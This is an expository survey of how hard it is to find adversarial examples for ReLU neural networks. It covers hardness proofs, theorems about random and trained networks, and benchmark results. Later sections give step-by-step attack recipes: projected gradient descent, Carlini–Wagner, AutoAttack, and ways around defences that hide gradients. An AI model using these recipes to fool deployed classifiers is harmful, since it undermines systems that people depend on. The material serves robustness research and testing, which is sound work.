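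Suppose an algorithm always returned a number a such that a ≤ maximum ≤ C · a, for some constant C. Then a would be positive exactly when the maximum is positive, so the algorithm would solve the NP-complete problem, however large C is. In a later paper, Froese and colleagues extend this to any multiplicative factor and show that approximation remains hard when the number of inputs is small, in the same W[1] sense as for exact search. If the number of layers is unlimited, it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive even with a single input.

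These theorems limit approximation less than they seem to, because an algorithm can fail to meet any multiplicative guarantee just by confusing 0 with a tiny positive number, which is a small error compared with the full range of the score. Wurm's network, which has three hidden layers, shows that coarser approximation is also hard. Its last layer subtracts m − 1 from the number of satisfied clauses and applies ReLU, so one violated clause reduces the score to 0. The output always lies between 0 and 1, and its maximum is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Always estimating the maximum as 1/2 gives an error of 1/2, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller error unless P = NP.

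Awasthi and colleagues point out that for quadratic classifiers whose score contains only products of two different input changes, approximating the distance within a ratio of γ is equivalent to approximating the score within a ratio of γ². Their factor of about √log d in distance therefore matches the best known ratio for the score, of order log d. A constant ratio is impossible unless every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial algorithm, one whose running time is only slightly more than polynomial.

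### Bounds that relied on the Unique Games Conjecture

None of the theorems above depends on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, but some related bounds did. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, where each constraint makes the value of either variable determine the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from games where every assignment satisfies almost none. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026. Bounds that assumed the conjecture now hold unless P = NP.

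One approximation result concerns Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by r never changes its output by more than Lr. If the original label's score leads by 2 and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of 10, no fooling input is closer than 0.2. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) studies an upper bound on L for networks with one hidden layer, calculated as if the units could switch on and off independently. In the ℓ∞ norm, a semidefinite program approximates this bound to within a factor of Grothendieck's constant, which is less than 1.783.

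Wang and colleagues describe this calculation as essentially a known matrix problem. Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2009 that, if the conjecture is true, approximating that problem to within a factor smaller than Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard. The result has since been proved without the conjecture. In the ℓ2 norm, the corresponding factor is √(π/2), about 1.25, and the hardness proof never needed the conjecture. Both results limit how well a defender can estimate the safe distance by this method, but neither directly concerns the search for a fooling input.

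Goemans and Williamson published an algorithm in 1995 that splits people into two groups and always separates at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of friendships. Aaronson also reports a direct proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP. Over the cube, the highest score of the ReLU network with two units per friendship equals the largest number of friendships that can be separated, so the same limit applies to approximating that score.

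### A point that no small step improves

An attacker can also start somewhere in the allowed region and repeatedly step along the gradient, the direction that raises the score fastest. If a step leaves the region, the attacker moves to the nearest point inside it. The search stops when the next step would raise the score by less than some precision δ.

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) analysed this as a search problem (for minimising, which only reverses the signs). A proposed stopping point is easy to check by calculating one more step. A stopping point always exists, because a continuous score has a maximum on a closed, bounded region, and no step from the maximum can raise it. The problem is therefore total and belongs to TFNP.

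Total problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, by an argument of Megiddo and Papadimitriou. Suppose a total problem T were NP-hard. A fast program could then translate any formula into an instance of T, and a second fast program could use any solution of that instance to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. This would give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that it is unsatisfiable:

1. Translate the formula into an instance of T. Since T is total, the instance has a solution, and since T is in FNP, the solution is short.
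2. Present that solution as the proof.
3. To check it, repeat the translation, confirm that the solution is correct, and run the second program, which reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

No false proof can pass, because the second program gives the right answer for every correct solution. All problems in coNP would then have short proofs for their "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP. In particular, every ReLU network with no fooling input in the allowed region would have a short proof that none exists there. The argument doesn't apply to the search for fooling inputs itself. That search isn't total, so there may be no solution to present in step 2.

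Theorists sort the problems in TFNP by the reason a solution must exist. Two of the main classes are:

- **PLS** (polynomial local search). One program gives a score to each of $2^n$ candidates, and another proposes a next candidate from any given one. A solution is a candidate whose proposed successor is no better. Following the proposals must lead to one, since the score can't keep rising forever.
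- **PPAD**. A program describes arrows between $2^n$ points, with at most one arrow into and one out of each point. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. Following the arrows from the given point must lead to an end, since returning to an earlier point would require a second arrow into it or an arrow into the start.

In both PLS and PPAD, the walk can take exponentially many steps, and no known shortcut always works. Gradient search belongs to both classes. Each step raises the score, as in PLS. A step is also a continuous map from the region to itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one point unmoved. Finding such a fixed point is a typical PPAD problem.

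In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS (continuous local search) for problems with both properties, and conjectured that it is smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS, the set of problems in both classes. Fearnley and colleagues disproved this by showing that the two are equal. They proved that finding a stopping point of gradient descent is as hard as any problem in PPAD ∩ PLS, even for a function of two variables on a square. If we had a fast algorithm for it, we could take any PPAD problem and any PLS problem and always solve at least one of them quickly. Most theorists doubt this is possible, and a standard assumption in cryptography also implies that CLS contains hard problems.

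The theorem assumes that the function is smooth, meaning that neither its value nor its gradient changes faster than a stated rate. It also requires very high precision. Every step before the search stops raises the score by at least δ, so if the score can vary by 10 and δ is 0.001, the search takes at most 10,000 steps. This bound is polynomial in 1/δ, but δ = $10^{-100}$ takes only about a hundred digits to write and raises the bound to $10^{101}$ steps. The problem is believed to be hard only when δ is exponentially small, far below what an attacker needs.

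The search can also stop at a minimum or at a saddle point, which is a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another, because the gradient is zero at these points as well as at local maxima. Even deciding whether a given point is a local optimum is coNP-hard for general smooth functions.

ReLU networks are not smooth, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A search can therefore stop at a point that could still be improved. Take the score b/10 − |a| − 0.05, with a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1. From the point (0.02, 0), a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (−0.08, 0.01), which lowers the score from −0.07 to −0.129, so the search stops. But raising b alone to 1 raises the score to 0.03, so (0.02, 1) is a fooling input. A smaller step size would help in this example, but no step size suits every ReLU network.

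Checking whether a point is a true local maximum is hard for these networks too. In the weighted friendship network, multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The output is 0 at the origin, and if it is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local maximum exactly when the output is never positive, and deciding whether that is the case is coNP-complete.

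### When any fooling input will do

A local maximum need not be a fooling input. In the four-pixel example with ε = 0.1, a search that starts with a negative brightness difference t gets stuck at a score of −0.1.

An attacker can accept any fooling input within ε, even if another is closer or scores higher. If the closest one is 1/255 away and ε is 8/255, the attacker can accept one that is eight times as far away. If the highest score in the region is 10, a point that scores 0.1 also fools the classifier. The worst-case theorems still apply to this easier task, because the networks used in their proofs either have no fooling inputs or have only ones that are hard to find.

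A larger ε can also turn a poor local maximum into a fooling input. In the four-pixel example, the label changes when t falls below −0.3. t can fall as low as 0.2 − 4ε, which is below −0.3 when ε exceeds 0.125. Both local maxima are then fooling inputs, so the simple search succeeds whether t starts above or below 0.

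## Asking about typical networks instead of the worst ones

A network built from a 3SAT formula can be very hard to fool, but an attacker is unlikely to encounter one. Knowing how hard the search is for a typical network would be more useful, and theorists have to define "typical" before they can prove anything about it. The simplest choice is to draw every weight at random, as engineers do before training a network. For most such networks, a program can find a fooling input with a single step along the gradient.

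### Why one step is enough

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with d inputs and one layer of k hidden units. They drew each incoming weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and set each output weight to 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The label is the sign of the output f(x). The input values have a typical size of 1, so the input has length √d, which is about 55 for a colour image with 3,072 values.

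Three facts then hold with high probability:

- The output has a size of about 1, however large d and k are. It is a sum of k terms of size about 1/√k with random signs, and most of them cancel.
- The gradient also has a constant length, about 0.7 for ReLU units. This length is the slope of the output in its steepest direction.
- The gradient barely changes over a step of constant length.

If the gradient did not change, f would be linear, and the output would reach 0 after a step of length |f(x)| divided by the slope. With an output of 0.5 and a slope of 0.7, the step length is about 0.7. For ReLU units, the ratio of output to slope is close to a standard normal variable, so a step of length 1 is typical and a step of length 2 is enough in about 95% of networks. A step of length 1 is 1.8% of the length of the image. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values, each changes by 0.018.

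The step can be this short because the gradient behaves like a random direction, and a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed input. The output of a ReLU network without added constants is exactly the dot product of its gradient and its input, so it is only about 1/55 of what it would be if the two pointed the same way (about 0.7 × 55, or 39). An attacker only has to cancel this small output.

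The third fact is the hardest to prove. For smooth units, Bubeck and colleagues bound the second derivatives, which limits the change in the gradient to roughly 1/√d per unit of distance. ReLU networks are not smooth, but a step of length 1 typically moves a unit's weighted sum z by only about 0.018, while z has a typical size of 1, so the step switches few units on or off. For a step in a direction unrelated to the weights, a rough calculation shows 0.6% of the units switching, which changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length.

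A change of this size barely weakens the attack. Bubeck and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length along the step, the output changes by at least 90% of what a linear function would predict. An attacker who takes a step 1.2 times the length given by the linear calculation will therefore flip the label.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are easy to fool because they are nearly linear, and showed in experiments that one gradient step is often enough to fool them. The theorem confirms their explanation for random networks.

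### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth, but each layer must be much narrower than the one before, with the ratio of their widths shrinking to 0 as d grows. If every layer were a tenth as wide as the previous one, a network with 3,072 inputs would have only three units in its third hidden layer.

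Their proof works even if the gradient changes direction. A random layer that shrinks its input this much can still produce outputs in every direction after many of the units feeding into it have switched off, so the slope stays above a positive constant everywhere near the input. The output starts at no more than a constant times √(log d), so an attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps must flip the label within a distance of about √(log d).

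Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on networks trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They used networks with two to eight layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, scaled the images to length 28, and attacked 1,000 of them by gradient descent. For most of these images, the attack found a fooling input at a distance of a few units.

For a single hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues removed the requirement that widths shrink. Their theorem for ReLU units allows widths from about d log² d up to about exp(d^0.24). These limits are compatible only when d is very large. At d = 3,072, ignoring constants, the lower limit is about 200,000 units and the upper limit is about 1,000. They also found that the attacker can replace the gradient with the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. This direction does not depend on the input,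 so the same change, either added or subtracted, fools the network on most inputs.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the one-step attack to networks of any constant depth, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. The constant in the step length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Some limit on depth is necessary. Each random ReLU layer pulls different inputs closer together in direction. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine of the angle after a wide layer is about

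(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ

The angle between two perpendicular inputs shrinks to 71° after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, a suitably wide network with at least d³ layers gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. Such a network gives all these inputs the same label, so none of them can fool it, but it is also useless as a classifier.

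Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any kind of unit. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the input x, but Montanari and Wu show this only for the direction in which the attacker moves. This is still difficult because that direction comes from the gradient, which depends on the same random weights as the network. They handle this dependence by tracking what the gradient calculation reveals about the weights. In the first layer, running the network on x reveals only the part of each weight vector along x, which is one dimension out of d. The rest is still random, so the proof can treat it as newly drawn.

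Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a proof has far fewer independent random numbers to use. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that fooling inputs exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth and any width. The relative distance is about 1/√d, but here d counts only the input's channels, meaning the values stored at each position. A colour image has three channels, which is too few for the theorem to guarantee anything.

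The proof also gives no way to find the fooling inputs. It relies on isoperimetry, the fact that in high dimensions almost every point of a sphere lies close to any region that covers a noticeable share of it. Rotating the values at each position of an input does not change how likely the input is to lie close to a random network's boundary between labels. A fixed input is therefore as likely to lie close to the boundary as a randomly rotated one, and almost every rotated input does.

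Daniely and Mehalel (2026) supplied an algorithm in February, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They prove the same three facts about output, gradient and change in gradient for random convolutional networks of constant depth, so a single gradient step of constant length flips the label with probability at least 0.95. To analyze the convolutions, they split the input into frequencies, because a convolution acts on each frequency separately. Their theorem requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that it also holds for ReLU.

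| Source | Network (constant depth) | Units | Limits on width | Relative distance | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | 1/√d, up to logarithms | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | ReLU or smooth | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also above d log² d | 1/√d | One gradient step |
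| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | ReLU | No exponential gaps between layers | 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Almost any | No upper limit | Barely above 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional | ReLU | No upper limit | 1/√(input channels), up to logarithms | None |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Smooth, not ReLU | Limited growth between layers | 1/√(all input values) | One gradient step |

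Nobody can improve much on a distance of 1/√d for random networks in general. Daniely and Mehalel point out that even a random linear classifier usually requires a change of about that size.

### Random inputs to any classifier

Isoperimetry applies to any classifier that gives each label to a noticeable share of inputs, whatever its weights. Montanari and Wu note that isoperimetry explains why fooling inputs are everywhere but not why they are easy to find. Their example is a very deep random network that uses both labels. It must have fooling inputs, but its output is so rough that a single gradient step will probably miss them.

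Mahloujifar and Mahmoody partly closed this gap in 2019 with an attack that runs in polynomial time. It works on any classifier but assumes that the input is drawn at random, with each of its n values independent of the others. Suppose a random input has some constant chance of being one the attacker wants, such as an input with the other label. The attack can then turn a typical input into one of these by changing on the order of √n of its values.

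Coin flips show why so few changes are enough. In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads is between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. If S contains every sequence with at least 5,000 heads, then turning over at most 100 coins, or 1% of them, puts almost any sequence in S.

For a general classifier, the attacker does not know which values to change, so the attack goes through all of them one at a time. For each value, it fills in the remaining ones at random many times and estimates how often the resulting input is in S. It changes the current value only if another choice would raise this chance considerably. The attack needs only a way to draw random values and test whether an input is in S, not a gradient.

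In 2020, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody reduced the number of changes to the best possible order. If a random input is in S with probability μ, their attack needs about √(n ln(1/(μδ))) changes to succeed on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The attack is fast unless μ or δ is extremely small. For n = 3,072 and μ = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 170 changed values, up to a constant factor.

This attack works even on classifiers built from 3SAT formulas if both labels are common, but in the hardness proofs they are not. If a formula with 300 variables has a single satisfying assignment, a random point in the cube rounds to that assignment with probability $2^{-300}$, so random sampling would almost certainly never find a "yes".

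The assumption of independent values is badly wrong for photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. The distance is also a poor measure of whether people can see a change. It counts how many values change but not by how much, so each of the 170 values could go from black to white.

### Networks trained on idealised data

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so theorems about independent random weights no longer apply. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves a result about trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, uses one of two standard loss functions, and reaches a point where the network classifies every training example correctly.

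Earlier work had shown that if such training continues forever, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimization problem. The problem is to make the weights as small as possible while giving every training example an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network satisfying these conditions is easy to fool if the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other.

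A linear classifier shows where the weakness comes from. Suppose there are m perpendicular training examples, each of length √d and labeled 1 or −1. The smallest weights that output the correct label for every example are the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Moving an input along one example by 1/m of that example's length changes the output by 1/m. An attacker can move along all m examples at once so that these changes add up to 1. Because the examples are perpendicular, the combined step has a length of only √(d/m). With d = 3,072 and m = 1,024, that is 1.7, compared with an image length of 55.

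A ReLU network can avoid this weakness. Vardi and colleagues construct one with a separate hidden unit for each example, active only near that example. In the perpendicular case, flipping the label of any training example then requires a change of nearly √d/4, or almost 14. Training instead converges to a network in which a change of order √(d/m) flips every training example, as in the linear classifier, provided that both labels are reasonably common.

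The attacker doesn't need to see the network. To compute the change, the attacker multiplies each training example by its label, adds up the results, and scales the sum. The attacker then subtracts this change from inputs with a positive label and adds it to inputs with a negative label. The same change therefore fools every network that this kind of training could produce from the same data.

The theorem applies only when there are at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) training examples, where p is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. For perpendicular examples and d = 3,072, the limit is 1,024. For examples in random directions, which are only nearly perpendicular, the limit is of order √d/log d, which is fewer than ten. Real training sets are far larger, but in experiments Vardi and colleagues found that the same change still flipped the classification of almost all the training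 examples when there were many more examples than dimensions.

They proved this only for the examples used in training, while an attacker usually wants to change the label of a new image. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, covered new inputs by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and that all inputs in a cluster have the same label. With somewhat more than k training examples, the trained network labels most new inputs correctly, even if it has far more weights than examples. But a change much shorter than √d flips the label of a typical new input. There exists another network for which this takes a change of order √d. As before, the change depends on the data but not on the network.

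Frei and colleagues allow any number of training examples but restrict the clusters. For d = 3,072, with perpendicular centres and noise of standard deviation 1/√d (about 0.018) in each value, their condition permits at most nine clusters. With noise of standard deviation 1, it permits none at this d.

The result also depends on the type of hidden unit. Min and Vidal showed in 2025 that for data in perpendicular clusters, the same kind of training does find a robust network if the hidden units output a power of ReLU instead of ReLU.

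### Adding noise to a hard network

Random and trained networks may be easy to fool because they lack the precise structure of a network built from a formula. A little noise in the weights might destroy that structure. If so, networks that are hard to fool would be rare, and other networks with similar weights would be easy to fool.

Smoothed analysis is a way to test this idea. An adversary picks the worst instance, and the theorist adds random noise to every number in it and averages the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, even though it takes exponential time on some specially constructed instances.

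Suppose an adversary picks a ReLU network, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is then applied independently to every weight and constant. Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that if an exact verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of digits in its weights and 1/σ, whichever network the adversary picked, then NP would be contained in BPP. The result holds even for σ = $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) and networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per unit and original weights between −1 and 1.

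BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of decision problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at most a 1/3 chance of error on every instance. The exact fraction doesn't matter, because running the algorithm 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to well under 1%. BPP contains P, and most theorists expect the two to be equal, so they consider NP ⊆ BPP about as unlikely as P = NP.

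The proof uses the 3SAT network with four units per clause. The basic version of this network has a margin of 1/6 on either side of the threshold. A formula with m clauses gives a network with up to about 14m weights and constants, and the noise in them can add up. For 1,000 clauses and σ = $2^{-11}$, Soltanalian's bound on how far the noise can shift the output averages about 9, far more than the margin of 1/6.

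The version based on Håstad's theorem has a margin of m/60, or about 17 for 1,000 clauses, which is enough to withstand the noise. The margin and the bound on the noise both grow in proportion to m, so a fixed σ works for networks of every size. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$.

A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a randomised algorithm for the formulas in Håstad's theorem:

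1. Make 64 copies of the formula with separate variables, so that there are at least 64 clauses, and build the network.
2. Add random noise to every weight and constant.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if it reports a fooling input, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, and the error in generating normally distributed noise on a computer adds at most another 1%. The total failure probability is at most about 2%, well below the 1/3 that BPP allows.

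Soltanalian also measured how much noise the bound tolerates when a network consists of many copies of a small block. If every block contributes to the margin, the noise level at which the bound still guarantees the right answer half the time hardly changes, from 0.00115 for one block to 0.00113 for 128. If only one block contributes, that noise level falls to 0.0000085.

### How the easy and hard cases fit together

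On a network whose weights are entirely random, one gradient step usually finds a fooling input, but adding a little random noise to a network that encodes a 3SAT formula does not make the search easy. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.0005, so it barely changes the weights that encode the formula, which are between 1/3 and 1 in size.

The 3SAT network also lacks the properties that make random networks easy to fool. At the grey image in the centre of the cube, its output is about m/2 below the threshold, or nearly 500 for a formula with 1,000 clauses, rather than close to it. The network is not close to linear there either, because every literal unit is exactly at its switching point and even a tiny step can switch a large share of them on. Noise moves the switching points only slightly.

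Exact verification is also a different task from attack, because a verifier has to give the right answer for every allowed distance. If a gradient step of length 1.2 fools a random network, the attacker has succeeded, but a verifier might still have to determine whether a fooling input exists within 0.6. None of the theorems about random networks gives a fast way to do that, so exact verification could be hard even for networks that are easy to attack.

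A large network trained on photographs is neither a random network nor a slightly disturbed formula, so none of these theorems applies to it directly. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, but some clearly do not. Engineers can train a network on fooling inputs so that it resists attacks with one gradient step. Bubeck and colleagues point to a 2018 finding by Madry and colleagues that attacks with many steps still fool such networks. If the output were nearly linear across the allowed region, the extra steps would gain almost nothing.

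## Running a gradient attack and judging a failure

A single gradient step usually fools a network with random weights. Against trained networks, attackers take many steps and often restart from several points. If the search finds a fooling input, running the network once on that input confirms it. If the search fails, either the search region contains no fooling input or the search missed one, and the attacker can't tell which from the failure alone.

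### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard test in 2018. For a colour image with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, it works as follows:

1. Choose a loss, a number that rises as the network gets closer to a wrong label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the original label.
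2. Start from a random point in the allowed region.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 brightness values. This takes one pass forwards through the network and one backwards.
4. Move each value by a fixed step, such as 2/255, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Project the result back into the region, by returning any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.
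6. Run the network on the new image and stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 3, and after a set number of steps restart from a new random point.

Step 4 ignores the size of the gradient because, under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack on a linear classifier changes every input value by as much as the limit allows. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker instead moves a fixed distance along the gradient and, if the total change is longer than ε, shrinks it to length ε.

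The main settings of a gradient attack are the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, which is typical of recent evaluations. Even an attack with 100 steps and ten restarts tries only 1,000 of the roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images.

### What Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack add

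The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a network is very confident. Suppose there are two labels and the original label's score is 110 higher than the other's. The probability of the other label is then about $e^{-110}$, or $10^{-48}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number. The computer rounds it to 0, so the gradient is exactly 0 and PGD never moves. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the scores by 1,000, without changing any label or making the network safer.

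The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 avoids the problem by working with the scores directly. In its ℓ2 form, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(original label's score − highest other score, −κ)

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes towards a wrong label. The attack tries several values of c to find a good balance between them. The number κ sets how large the wrong label's lead must be before the second term stops rewarding further increases. *Attack as Defense* (2021) explains that Carlini and Wagner raised κ to make fooling inputs work on other networks, and finds that a large κ requires much larger changes.

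AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, has no settings for the user to tune. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy and a step size that shrinks when progress slows.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, the lead of the original label divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged.
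- FAB looks for the nearest fooling input by repeatedly treating the boundary between labels as flat and stepping towards it.
- Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradient.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models and found overestimates of robustness of more than ten percentage points.

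### Results on image classifiers

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which the attack fails. A measured value is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed on more images.

Networks with ordinary training have almost no robust accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks*, on the aggregator site CodeSOTA, lists a 100% success rate for AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm against an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes.

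The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the inputs that fool it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 such networks published up to 2024 and compared them with the best accuracy of any ordinary network on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000.

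| Dataset | Norm and ε | Networks | Best ordinary network, unaltered images | Adversarially trained, unaltered images (mean) | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 99.5% | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

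Part of the accuracy gap on unaltered images comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the table row.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results relevant to how much the choice of attack matters. The results cover four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

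| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

On ResNet-101, the last two columns differ by 43 images, so at least 43 images had a fooling input that 100 steps of PGD failed to find.

### A stalled search on the two-clause network

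The two-clause network from the hardness proof is small enough that we can trace such a failure by hand. It encodes the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), and its label changes when the output exceeds 1/2. Setting x₃ to 1 satisfies both clauses, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂.

The search starts at the centre of the cube, where the output is −1/3 and all six literal units are exactly at their switching point. ReLU has slope 0 on one side of that point and 1 on the other, and software commonly sets the derivative there to 0. The literal units then contribute nothing to the gradient.

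That leaves the two overflow units, which are on and lower the output. Raising x₁ increases the mean literal value in one clause and decreases it in the other by the same amount, so its effects cancel, and the same is true of x₂. Raising x₃ increases both means. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, −2/3), and the search lowers x₃, away from the value that satisfies both clauses. With steps of 0.1, as in PGD:

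| Stage | Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.333 |
| After 1 step | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | −0.267 |
| After 5 steps | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| After any further steps | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Raise x₁ by 0.01 | (0.51, 0.5, 0) | 0.003 |
| 1 step later | (0.61, 0.4, 0) | 0.137 |
| 2 steps later | (0.71, 0.3, 0) | 0.270 |
| 3 steps later | (0.81, 0.2, 0) | 0.403 |
| 4 steps later | (0.91, 0.1, 0) | 0.537 |

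After five steps the overflow units have also reached their switching point, so the computed gradient is zero and the search stalls. A small change to x₁ switches on one literal unit and one overflow unit, which restarts the search. Four steps later the label changes. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 would have worked equally well, with the roles of x₁ and x₂ swapped.

The method caused the stall. This instance is easy, since six of the cube's eight corners are fooling inputs. At the centre, raising x₃ would have increased the output as fast as lowering it did, but the program could not detect this because the derivative was set to 0.

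Random restarts fix the problem here. From a random starting point, the search moves every value away from 1/2 and ends at the corner nearest that point. Each restart has a three in four chance of success, so the chance that ten all fail is about one in a million.

In networks built this way from larger formulas, the gradient also never pushes a value back towards 1/2. Each restart therefore does no better than guessing an assignment at random, which is almost certain to fail if only one of $2^{300}$ assignments works. An attacker who sees only that the output has stopped rising cannot tell this case from the easy one.

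### Gradients that mislead

Some defences make gradients useless without removing the fooling inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the three types of obfuscated gradients that the paper identified.

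With shattered gradients, some part of the defence has no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is 0. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass but leave it out when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

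Other defences randomise the gradients, for instance by shifting the image or adding noise before each run. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, and averaging 100 independent runs reduces the random error to a tenth. The attacker also needs repeated runs to confirm success, since the same image may get different labels from one run to the next.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs many computations in sequence, each on the output of the last. If each of 50 computations halves the gradient, about $10^{-15}$ of it is left. The attacker then needs another way to compute the gradient, such as rewriting the defence as a simpler calculation with the same result.

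Athalye and colleagues also described five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that only query the network succeed more often than attacks that use its weights.
- An attack with no limit on distance still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds fooling inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

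The second sign is a warning because an attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that measured robustness can be partly genuine and partly due to misleading gradients.

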